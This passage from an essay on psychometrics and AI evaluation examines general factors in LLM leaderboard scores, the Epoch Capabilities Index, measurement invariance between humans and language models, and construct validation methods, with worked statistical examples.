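Kearns also relies on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how probable a statistical model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. With transformed scores, including the AI models' size improves the AIC by about 3,300. That is a large improvement, but an AI model's size helps predict its scores whatever the factors stand for.

Chi-squared, however, rises from 1,547 to 2,127 when size is added. The version with size assumes that size affects the 19 tasks only through the five factors, which adds 14 restrictions. If all 14 held, chi-squared would rise by about 14 rather than 580. Size therefore seems to affect some tasks directly, although with over 4,000 models even slight direct effects will be detectable.

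Kearns interprets the three large factors in the structured capabilities model as capabilities. The first loads mostly on counting, simple parsing and detecting sentiment, the second on sarcasm, humour and common-sense causal judgement, and the third on keeping track of a situation over several steps. Each factor starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so the factors may partly reflect task difficulty.

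In the last part of the thesis, Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for model size alone.

The gain over principal components isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns's test treats the two sets of errors as independent samples, though both come from the same tasks. A paired test on the same figures gives a p of about 0.18, which is still not significant. One task, on temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the total difference.

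The poor result for size alone seems more informative. If the main dimension in these scores were only size, size should predict a new task about as well as the components do, but its error is more than twice as large. I would therefore draw a weaker conclusion than Kearns does, that size accounts for about half of the general factor in these tasks and nobody has shown what the rest is.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

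Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the same leaderboard but analysed answers to individual questions. They covered 4,287 models and all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA, the hardest problems in MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR (reasoning that combines many pieces of information) and IFEval (following instructions). The benchmarks contain over 20,000 questions, too many to analyse at once, so they drew a small random sample of questions from each benchmark, fitted six rival structures to the combined sample, and repeated this 400 times.

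| Structure | What it assumes | CFI | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| General factor | One factor behind every question | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.84 | 0.95 |
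| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark factors can correlate | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The AUC measures how well each structure predicts answers that Hardy and colleagues held back. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which fits the correlations better than every other structure except the correlated bifactor. The correlated bifactor predicts held-out answers much worse and has probably fitted noise. Statistical tests favoured the bifactor model over the simpler structures in all 400 samples.

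The model's RMSEA of 0.05 is good, but its CFI of 0.84 is well short of the usual 0.95 cut-off. Hardy and colleagues reply that the conventional cut-offs come from studies with far fewer test-takers. The AUC doesn't favour a general factor either, because independent factors predict just as well. The case for the general factor therefore depends on the correlations between benchmarks.

Another check was to shuffle the questions among the benchmarks at random and refit the structures. The bifactor model's CFI fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the single general factor's 0.76. So nearly half of its advantage over the single factor comes from having more parameters, not from how the benchmarks group the questions. Hardy and colleagues also acknowledge that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor, and that nobody has studied whether this happens with language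 models too.

Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions with correlated errors under all six structures, so none achieved local independence. All six also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate. A shared nuisance factor, such as skill with an answer format, would have this effect because it influences performance on questions from different benchmarks.

The main exception was IFEval and MuSR, whose questions were less closely related than the structures implied. This may result from what developers do to models after initial training. Models that used a chat template, which lays out a prompt as a conversation, were 1.82 units higher on IFEval's own factor and 1.03 units lower on MuSR's.

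Model size was associated mostly with the general factor. A tenfold increase in parameters corresponded to a rise of 1.05 units on the general factor and 0.52 on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, but almost no change on those specific to GPQA (0.07) and BIG-Bench Hard (−0.05). Hardy and colleagues suggest that knowledge grows with scale while complex reasoning gains little. However, the benchmark-specific effects are what remains after removing the general factor. If larger models reason better and this raises their scores on every benchmark, the improvement will appear in the general factor.

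### Contributors and the top of the ranking

Hardy and colleagues also used generalizability theory to divide up the variance in benchmark scores. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, contributors for 8.6%, model architecture for 4.2%, and the type of model and its later training for 1.9%. Interactions and unexplained variation made up the rest. A "contributor" is the account that uploaded a model, combined with whether the model or its base model had since disappeared from the site. It is a rough proxy for things the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data, computing budget and skill.

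If we leave out difficulty, which doesn't affect the ranking of models, contributors account for 8.6 of the remaining 57 points, or 15%. But when Hardy and colleagues estimated latent abilities and controlled for size and type of training, the contributors' share was only 3%. The share attributed to who made a model therefore depends on what else the analysis includes.

They then ranked the models by the general factor, using a regression that accounted for size, type of training and contributor. The new ranking has a correlation of 0.86 with the published one. Yet only one of the about 43 models in the published top 1% stayed there, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%. If scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.86 would have kept about half of the top 1% in place.

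Hardy and colleagues attribute the turnover to noise and other artefacts that matter most at the top. This is plausible, because a model can reach the top of a public leaderboard through luck or by training for the test. But the method probably also contributes. A regression of this kind pulls each estimate towards the average for similar models, especially when each run uses only a small sample of questions. It therefore lowers the estimate for a small model with an outstanding score partly because the model is small, whether or not the score reflects its ability.

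### Other benchmarks, other structures

A general factor also appears in data from outside the Open LLM Leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A standard test for the number of factors indicated one. That factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

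Haznitrama and colleagues see the single factor as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. They built new tests from three used in neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. One part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. They tested at most ten models, so the true correlation could be far from 0.09, but the result raises the possibility that the single factor results partly from which benchmarks people choose to run.

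Safety benchmarks have a different structure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. A one-factor model explained only 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. A three-factor model explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

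HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward a model for refusing harmful requests, load in one direction on a factor named refusal strictness. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, loads in the opposite direction, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses more of everything will therefore do better on some safety benchmarks and worse on others, and an average over all eight doesn't show this. The truthfulness factor is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

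The remaining factor, contextual harm, is less well supported. It depends on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which have a correlation of 0.58. They are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, where software looks for set phrases in a reply, so the factor could reflect the scoring method rather than harm in context. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three, and one version of their test for the number of factors favoured two.

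### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, takes a single dimension as its starting point. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks using the equation

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. This is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Given enough overlap in which models took which benchmarks, Epoch can put old and new models on one scale even though the old benchmarks are now too easy and the new ones were once too hard.

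In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap equals about four months of progress.

Like other latent variables, C has no natural zero or unit, so it makes no sense to say that a model scoring 174 is 3% more capable than one scoring 169.

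The equation also shows why a change in a percentage score is hard to interpret. The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 74.2%, which on this curve requires C to rise by 3.5/α. That is a small gain in capability if the curve is steep (a large α) and a large gain if it is shallow. Evaluators can only estimate α by comparing the exam with other benchmarks.

The index assumes one dimension, so it can't be evidence that there is only one. A model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at everything else will get a higher C if people have mostly tested it on coding. The stronger the general factor is among the models the index covers, the better the index summarizes them.

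### What the general factor might be

Model size is the obvious candidate to explain the general factor, because the two correlate in every study that checked. Larger models might have more of some general ability that raises all their scores, or they might have more of many unrelated skills that each grow with size. If the skills were unrelated, scores on different tasks should not correlate among models of equal size, but in Kearns's data they still did.

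The number of parameters is only a crude measure of scale, though. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much data they were trained on, and the one trained on more data tends to do better on everything. Some of the correlation between scores that remains among models of the same size probably comes from these differences in training data.

Training efforts differ in more than quantity. Developers with better data, more experienced staff and more time for tuning are likely to get higher scores on all benchmarks. Training on leaked questions, or on practice material that resembles the benchmarks, is likely to have the same effect. Hardy and colleagues' results for contributors are consistent with both explanations but can't distinguish between them.

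A shared test format could also produce a general factor. All 19 of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice, and the leaderboard's software counted the letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer. A model that is bad at matching letters to options would lose marks on every task. Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hardy and colleagues found a general factor across six benchmarks that include IFEval, where a model has to write its reply. But all six still use short written tasks with checkable answers.

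Finally, the factor might be a real general ability. This is compatible with explanations based on spending, model size and data. A developer's spending could pay for a larger model and better data, which could produce a general ability that raises the scores. The factor would then correlate with spending, size and data because they cause the ability. But Thomson's pool of small abilities and the mutualism model would produce the same correlations without a general ability, so a strong factor doesn't establish whether one exists. Controlled training experiments could help answer that question, but leaderboard data can't, because size, data and developer all vary at once.

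### AI models as a sample

Factor analysts usually assume that test-takers are independent draws from some population. AI models on a leaderboard violate this assumption because many are fine-tuned versions, mergers or compressed copies of a few base models, and related models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

This makes the samples smaller than they look. Suppose a leaderboard has 4,000 models in 100 families of 40, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8. By the usual formula for clustered samples, they carry about as much information as

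4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.8) = 124

independent models. The standard error of a correlation of 0.42 would then be about 0.07 instead of 0.01. The largest families also have the most influence on the factors, so one popular base model with an unusual mix of strengths could shape the result for the whole leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by removing redundant models, and Hardy and colleagues by modelling contributors in part of their analysis. Kearns kept every model with complete results.

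Selective release distorts the correlations too. Kearns points out that companies may publish only models that do well in internal tests. Suppose two skills have a correlation of 0.6 among all the models a company trains, and it releases only those with an above-average total score. Among the released models, the correlation is 0.18, because a model that is weak in one skill must be strong in the other to be released. A researcher who sees only the released models would conclude that the skills have little in common.

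Public leaderboards can have the opposite problem, since anyone can submit a model and the range is enormous. Kearns's models run from under 1 billion parameters to over 140 billion. Imagine a benchmark with a loading of 0.8 across a sample like this, so that the general factor accounts for 64% of its variance. Among the leading models, the factor might vary only a quarter as much. If the error variance is unchanged, the factor's share drops to

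(0.64 × 0.25) / (0.64 × 0.25 + 0.36) = 31%

with the same benchmark and the same relation between ability and scores. Like reliability, the strength of the general factor depends on who is in the sample. A strong factor across thousands of models doesn't imply that one number is enough to compare the best three.

The population of models also changes quickly. The newest model in Burnell and colleagues' sample came out in January 2023. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its benchmarks no longer tested the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models. It covered downloadable models and never included those available only through a company's own service, such as Claude or GPT-5. Applying its results to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra means assuming that the factor structure has stayed the same through nearly two years of changes in training.

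Researchers could avoid most of these problems by training their own models and varying size, data and method independently. They could afford this only for fairly small models, so they would still have to assume that the largest models' scores have the same factor structure.

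## Whether a test measures the same thing in humans and AI systems

An evaluator who carries a factor structure over from one group of test-takers to another is relying on measurement invariance. This is the condition that test-takers from different groups who are equal on the construct have equal chances of each score. In symbols,

P(x | θ, group) = P(x | θ)

Under William Meredith's 1993 definition, a test is measurement invariant across groups if, once we know a test-taker's θ (its level of the construct being measured), learning its group doesn't change the probability of any score. The groups can still differ in their average θ. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to humans and language models, and call invariance a necessary condition for comparing measurements between populations. Developers rely on it when they compare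 a model's exam result with students' results.

### One item with two difficulties

Language models read text in units that usually contain several letters. A question such as how many times a letter occurs in a long word is therefore harder for them than for people, who see each letter. Suppose the question has a discrimination of 1 in both groups, but a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for models. At θ = 0, the chances of a correct answer are

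people: 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 50%

models: 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 12%

Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF): test-takers of equal ability have different chances on an item because they belong to different groups. (The difficulties are invented, and a model that spells the word out first or runs a line of code can avoid the problem.)

Suppose a test has five such questions and 15 ordinary ones, which have a difficulty of 0 for everyone. A person of average ability will get 10 of the 20 right on average. A model of the same ability will average 15 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.12, or 8.1. An evaluator who uses human norms to interpret that score will put the model at θ = −0.39, ahead of only 35% of people, when the correct figure is 50%.

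Equal totals can also be misleading. If five requests for obscure facts, which have a difficulty of 2 for people and 0 for models, replace five of the ordinary questions, both groups can now expect 8.1 correct answers, even though half of the test works differently for the two groups.

As with tool use, whether the gap counts as measurement error depends on the construct. It counts as error in a test of reasoning, but not in a test of spelling.

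### What each level of invariance permits

The common-factor model for standardized scores leaves out the intercept, which matters when we compare groups. With scores in their original units, the model is

x = τ + λθ + ε

where τ (tau) is the expected score of a test-taker with θ = 0. Researchers usually test invariance in stages, each of which adds a restriction to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it permits |
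| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | The number of factors and which items load on each | Saying that the test has the same parts in both groups |
| Metric | Also the loadings, λ | Comparing the size of differences within each group, and how θ relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, τ | Comparing the groups' averages on θ |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Comparing raw scores in full, including the chance of passing a cut-off |

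Suppose a test has a loading of 10 points per unit of θ for both people and models, but an intercept of 50 for people and 35 for models. A 10-point gap then means a one-unit difference in θ, whether it is between two people or two models. But a model with θ = 1 scores 45 on average, while a person with θ = 0 scores 50, so the less able test-taker gets the higher score. If the loadings also differed, say 10 for people and 5 for models, a 10-point gap would mean a difference of one unit between two people and two units between two models.

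The same distinction applies to items scored right or wrong. If an item's difficulty differs between the two groups, the effect is like that of a different intercept, and the item favours the same group at every level of ability. Psychometricians call this uniform differential item functioning (DIF). If the item's discrimination differs, the effect is like that of a different loading, and the size or even the direction of the advantage changes with ability (non-uniform DIF).

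None of these tests can detect a handicap that affects every item equally. In item response theory, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, θ − b, so models with θ = 0 on a test that is two units harder for them have the same chance of success on each item as models with θ = −2 on a fair test. To separate the two cases, an evaluator has to assume that some items, called anchors, are equally difficult for both groups. That assumption seems reasonable when only a few questions involve counting letters, but much less so when the possible handicap comes from how the whole test is presented, for example as a file full of diagrams.

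### Personality questionnaires

Most research comparing the structure of human and AI answers uses questionnaires about personality and attitudes. In an early example, *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people in the UK. They also gave the same questionnaires to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo about 400 times each, varying the randomness of the models' answers from run to run.

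Peereboom and colleagues couldn't run a formal test of invariance, which checks whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in people and language models, because the expected structure must first hold in each group. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. On the first questionnaire, which is meant to have six factors, the confirmatory factor model fitted the human answers only moderately (RMSEA 0.07, CFI 0.75). It gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. On the second questionnaire, about "dark" traits such as psychopathy, the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had too little in common for any factor to account for.

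This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "respondents" in each AI sample were repeated runs of one model, which differ only by random error. Random error has no reason to show the six factors that distinguish people. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reported a related problem, that changing the prompts did not produce variation random enough for a proper factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues themselves say that nobody knows whether a language model is more like a population or an individual.

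*Personality Without Persons* avoids this by treating each of 244 models, from 49 families, as one respondent to a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so the human five-trait structure did not hold at the configural level.

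Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, offer an explanation of such failures. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, and with 1,507 people on a set of tests of risk-taking. Their method uses the fact that some items are worded in reverse. Somebody high in neuroticism agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool". Let T be a respondent's trait, measured from the midpoint m of the scale, and B a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item is about. Apart from random error, the respondent's average answers are

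forward items: m + T + B

reversed items: m − T + B

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to every item has T = 0 and B = 1. The scorer flips the answers to reversed items, so those 4s become 2s. If half the items are reversed, the model's average is 3, which looks like an ordinary person's score.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, T, those with high forward averages have low reversed averages, so the correlation ρ between the two is negative. If they differ mainly in the response tendency, B, the correlation is positive. When T and B are unrelated, B's share of the variance is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so B's share was 9% among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, its share was 9–16% among people and 81–90% among models.

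It also produced misleading reliability figures. On tests with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests, the correlations between items fell to about zero. Across 29 tests, the share of reversed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

The result is least certain for the strongest systems. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The other ten, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias on average. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or whether the questions don't suit them, as may be true of an item like "I like to go to parties."

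Repeated testing can't determine whether a test measures the same thing in humans and AI systems. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models have stable and distinctive profiles over repeated administrations, but Meyer and colleagues found that the response tendency is also stable within a model, so it could account for the stability of the profiles.

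### Models that answer on behalf of people

Some researchers instead ask models to stand in for human survey respondents, and then check whether the simulated answers have the human factor structure. They often use Tucker's coefficient of congruence, which compares the loadings in one group (λ) with those in the other (λ′):

φ = Σλλ′ / √(Σλ² × Σλ′²)

By convention, two factors are treated as the same if the value is 0.95 or more, and as fairly similar at 0.85. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a median of 0.82 for generative language models and 0.97 for a subsample of 100 people. The models' answers were also too coherent, with an average correlation between items of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the same 100 people.

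The coefficient φ is lenient, because it is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size. If the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one group and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the other, φ is 2.20/2.30, or 0.96, even though the best item in one group is the worst in the other. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) therefore compares φ with the values that arise by chance. For a questionnaire on engagement at work, φ averaged 0.859 across models, but the chance average was 0.764 and ten models were within the chance range. On a questionnaire about work performance, the models did preserve the human structure.

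How well a model imitates people's answers is a separate question from whether the model itself has the trait. We can't infer much about ability tests from the answer to either question. Failures on personality questionnaires are only weak evidence that ability tests fail in the same way, because ability tests have right answers. A model that tends to agree with every statement can score as neurotic on a questionnaire, but that tendency won't get it through a chemistry exam. A preference for option A can still affect a multiple-choice score if the right answers aren't evenly spread across the options.

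### Tests of ability

There is much less research on ability. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots a 22-question school chemistry test that 931 students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. They used an older and a newer chatbot from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each chatbot both tests 20 times.

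On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but their scores on individual questions differed much more. On question 17, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot runs were right, while on question 22 the figures were 66% and 24%.

To allow for ability, Zeinfeld and colleagues fitted this equation to each question:

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

P is the chance of a correct answer, and R is the test-taker's score on all the other questions, which stands in for ability. G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, students and chatbots with the same R have the same chance of answering correctly. If only β₂ is nonzero, the question shows uniform DIF, and if β₃ is nonzero, it shows non-uniform DIF. A question counted as different only if the effect was statistically significant and improved the fit by a set minimum.

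The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions (four favoured the chatbots and six the students) and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions (six favoured the chatbots and four the students). Two chemistry experts who reviewed the flagged questions found that the chatbots did better than equally able students on questions involving a common student misconception, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. The chatbots did worse on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or calculations with many steps. The experts knew in advance which group each question favoured and didn't examine any unflagged questions, so their explanations are best treated as hypotheses.

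As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. The method then flagged no entrance exam questions and repeatedly flagged only a few chemistry questions. Question 5 was one of those few, so it probably shouldn't be among the ten.

This check is too lenient, though, because the 120 chatbot runs come from only six systems and so aren't independent. A fairer comparison would have used six students, each copied 20 times. Six students will differ from the rest of their class on many questions by chance, so some of the 20 flags may reflect the quirks of particular chatbots.

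A second, older method, Mantel–Haenszel, flagged far more questions and gave the opposite direction for all 20 questions that the first method flagged. Zeinfeld and colleagues attribute the disagreement to noise, but swapped group labels seem more likely, since noise would not reverse all 20. The first method's directions are probably right, because they match the raw gaps on the chemistry questions.

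*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested newer models on Spain's entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It compared 12 set-ups: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts. The best set-up answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly.

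If the models differed from the human candidates only in having more of the same single ability, the questions that are hardest for people should also be hardest for models. A simulation of that case gave an expected rank correlation of 0.63 between question difficulty for people and for models. The observed correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). What makes a question hard for a model is therefore partly different from what makes it hard for a doctor or nurse. The models had trouble with questions that included images, among others.

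All 12 set-ups answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, so only about 160 questions provide any information about what the models find difficult. The expected value of 0.63 depends on how the simulation was built, and two companies made all the models. Even so, this result and the chemistry test both suggest that the questions' difficulties for people and for models partly match but aren't equal, which would rule out scalar invariance. Neither study compared factor structures, so they don't establish whether the weaker levels of invariance hold.

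### Should evaluators abandon human tests?

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may return a number, but there is no pulse. Their argument can be broken into six steps:

1. A psychological test is more than a list of questions. Its scoring and interpretation depend on a measurement model that researchers fitted to the answers of a defined population.
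2. Outside that population the measurement model may fail. Nobody would use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to assess young children.
3. Language models don't belong to the population of any human test, so the loadings and intercepts may be different for them.
4. The construct may not carry over either, because psychologists developed it to describe creatures with bodies and social lives.
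5. Unless someone validates the construct and the measurement model again for language models, their scores can't be interpreted as measurements of the human trait.
6. Evaluators should therefore stop giving AI systems human tests and develop tests specifically for AI.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, and the evidence from questionnaires and exams supports them. Sühr and colleagues add that the usual evidence for human-like traits is easy to produce. Average human scores on the Big Five are between about 2.9 and 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a model can come close to them by giving the same answer to every item. Comparing averages is therefore unlikely to show that a model lacks a trait.

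The argument is weakest in the move from step 5 to step 6. Step 5 has an "unless" condition, so someone who wants to keep human tests can accept that step and do the validation.

Attempts at revalidation have had mixed results. In *Personality Without Persons*, Big Five items adapted for language models met experts' standards for relevant content, while the original items did not, but the five factors still didn't appear. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, had more success with the theory of planned behaviour, a framework from human psychology used to measure the intention to do one specific thing. Across 11 models, stated intentions matched behaviour about as well as they do in people, provided that both were measured in the same conversation. Big Five scores didn't match behaviour this well. Across separate conversations, intentions still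 matched behaviour only for some behaviours.

Revalidation looks more promising for exams. Zeinfeld and colleagues' method left 12 of the 22 chemistry questions and 30 of the 40 entrance-exam questions unflagged, and these could serve as anchors. An evaluator could then estimate the difficulty of the flagged questions separately for humans and AI systems, or drop them. Dropping them would leave a chemistry test without diagrams or long calculations, which covers less of the subject.

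Some uses of a human test don't require invariance. Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, distinguishes tests of linguistic performance, which can measure what a model does with language, from tests designed to reveal people's underlying competence, which in her view can't support the same conclusion about a model. A model may match human performance by different means, just as airplanes fly differently from birds. By the same reasoning, the claim that a model answers 95% of the questions on Spain's medical exams is about performance and requires no latent variable. Claiming that the model has a specialist trainee's medical knowledge does require invariance, because it compares positions on a construct.

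Designing tests for AI would not solve the problem either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a personality questionnaire written for language models. Its five factors reappeared in a second set of runs with congruences of at least 0.957, higher than for the human questionnaires. But the second set came from the same 25 models, and the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match their behaviour. A test that only AI systems can take also can't show how a model compares with a person, which is often what people want to know.

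I think Sühr and colleagues are right about personality questionnaires for now, but that their conclusion is too strong for exams. If an exam fails an invariance test, the results show which questions need attention, and most of the others may still be usable.

### Invariance between AI models

Evaluators usually give all AI models the same benchmark and compare total scores, which assumes that the benchmark measures the same thing in each model. Sühr and colleagues also question this assumption, using MMLU, which by their count has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Suppose model A gets 80% in law and 50% in chemistry, while model B gets 70% and 90%. A scores higher on the two subjects combined (76% to 73%), although B has the higher average by subject (80% to 65%). If A's developer had trained it further on legal texts, A would also do better on law questions than other models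 with the same general ability, which is differential item functioning between AI models.

The letter-counting question could also differ in difficulty between AI models. If its difficulty is 2 for models that answer directly and −3 for models that can run code, their chances of answering correctly at θ = 0 are 12% and 95%. Similarly, benchmarks that mix text with images contain questions that are harder for models that can't read images than for models with the same θ that can.

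Another questionnaire study, *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), analysed five language models' answers to a questionnaire on how students manage their own learning. The standard method for choosing the number of factors suggested four for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa. A second criterion kept favouring more factors for every model except GPT, so the exact numbers are doubtful.

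Training after the initial stage also seems to matter. *Personality Without Persons* found that it shifts Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits. This could be a real change in disposition or a change in intercepts that makes the same disposition look better, and the scores alone can't show which. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* examined the internals of 14 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as they predicted people's answers on one psychological scale from the same people's answers on another. Large models trained to follow instructions had an internal organisation that matched the relations between the scales, but base models, which have had only the initial training, did not.

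On capability benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found a link between chat templates and benchmark-specific factors, so two models with the same general factor can have different expected scores depending on how they receive the prompt. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for every model. If a benchmark is easier for one developer's models for reasons unrelated to capability, that could account for part of a five-point gap on the index.

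Evaluators could use the method that Zeinfeld and colleagues applied to chatbots and students to check whether a test measures the same thing in different kinds of model, for example those with and without extended reasoning. They would need many independently developed models of each kind, but only a handful of companies make frontier models. With so few companies, a difference between kinds of model is hard to distinguish from a difference between companies.

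## From a statistical factor to a named capability

A test can work the same way in every group of test-takers without anyone knowing what it measures. Factor analysis produces loadings, and the researcher must name the factor. Burnell and colleagues called one of their factors "reasoning", and Kearns interpreted his factors from the tasks with the highest loadings. A name like this is a hypothesis about what the tests have in common, and confirming it requires evidence other than the loadings used to choose it.

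Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that naming a factor adds a prediction. A researcher who only lists the tests that load on a factor makes no claim beyond the data, but summing up what those tests share implies that new tests with the same property will load on the factor too, and that tests without it won't.

The four invented benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on their common factor. If that factor is reasoning, a new reasoning test should correlate with them in the ratio 9 : 8 : 7 : 6, for instance at 0.63, 0.56, 0.49 and 0.42. A test of pure recall should correlate with them much less. If it correlates just as strongly, the name "reasoning" is wrong or too narrow.

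Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts, four of which (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities) share a large factor. "Manipulation of words" seems a good name for it. People with low scores also express themselves badly and misread complex directions, which supports the name. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, explained entirely in mime, turns out to load heavily on the same factor, and the psychologist has to rename it even though the original loadings have not changed.

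### Two capabilities and two formats

A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with different ways of measuring the same construct, and discriminant validity when it does not agree closely with measures of constructs that are supposed to differ. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new measure needs both. They propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

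Suppose evaluators give a large set of AI systems four tests: a multiple-choice test and an open-answer test for each of two capabilities, reasoning and knowledge. Each test loads 0.8 on its capability and 0.4 on its format. The two capabilities correlate at 0.3, and the formats are unrelated to each other and to the capabilities. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities over repeated runs.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, open answer | Knowledge, open answer |
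| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| Reasoning, open answer | 0.64 | 0.19 | (0.90) | |
| Knowledge, open answer | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.35 | (0.90) |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so do the two knowledge tests. Tests that differ in both capability and format correlate at 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.19. Tests that share only a format correlate at 0.35, because the shared format adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

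Campbell and Fiske check four things:

- Correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait should be clearly above zero and reasonably large.
- They should be higher than correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also be higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods are used.

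The table passes the first three checks because 0.64 is well above zero, 0.19 and 0.35. The fourth check needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them, which can't form a pattern.

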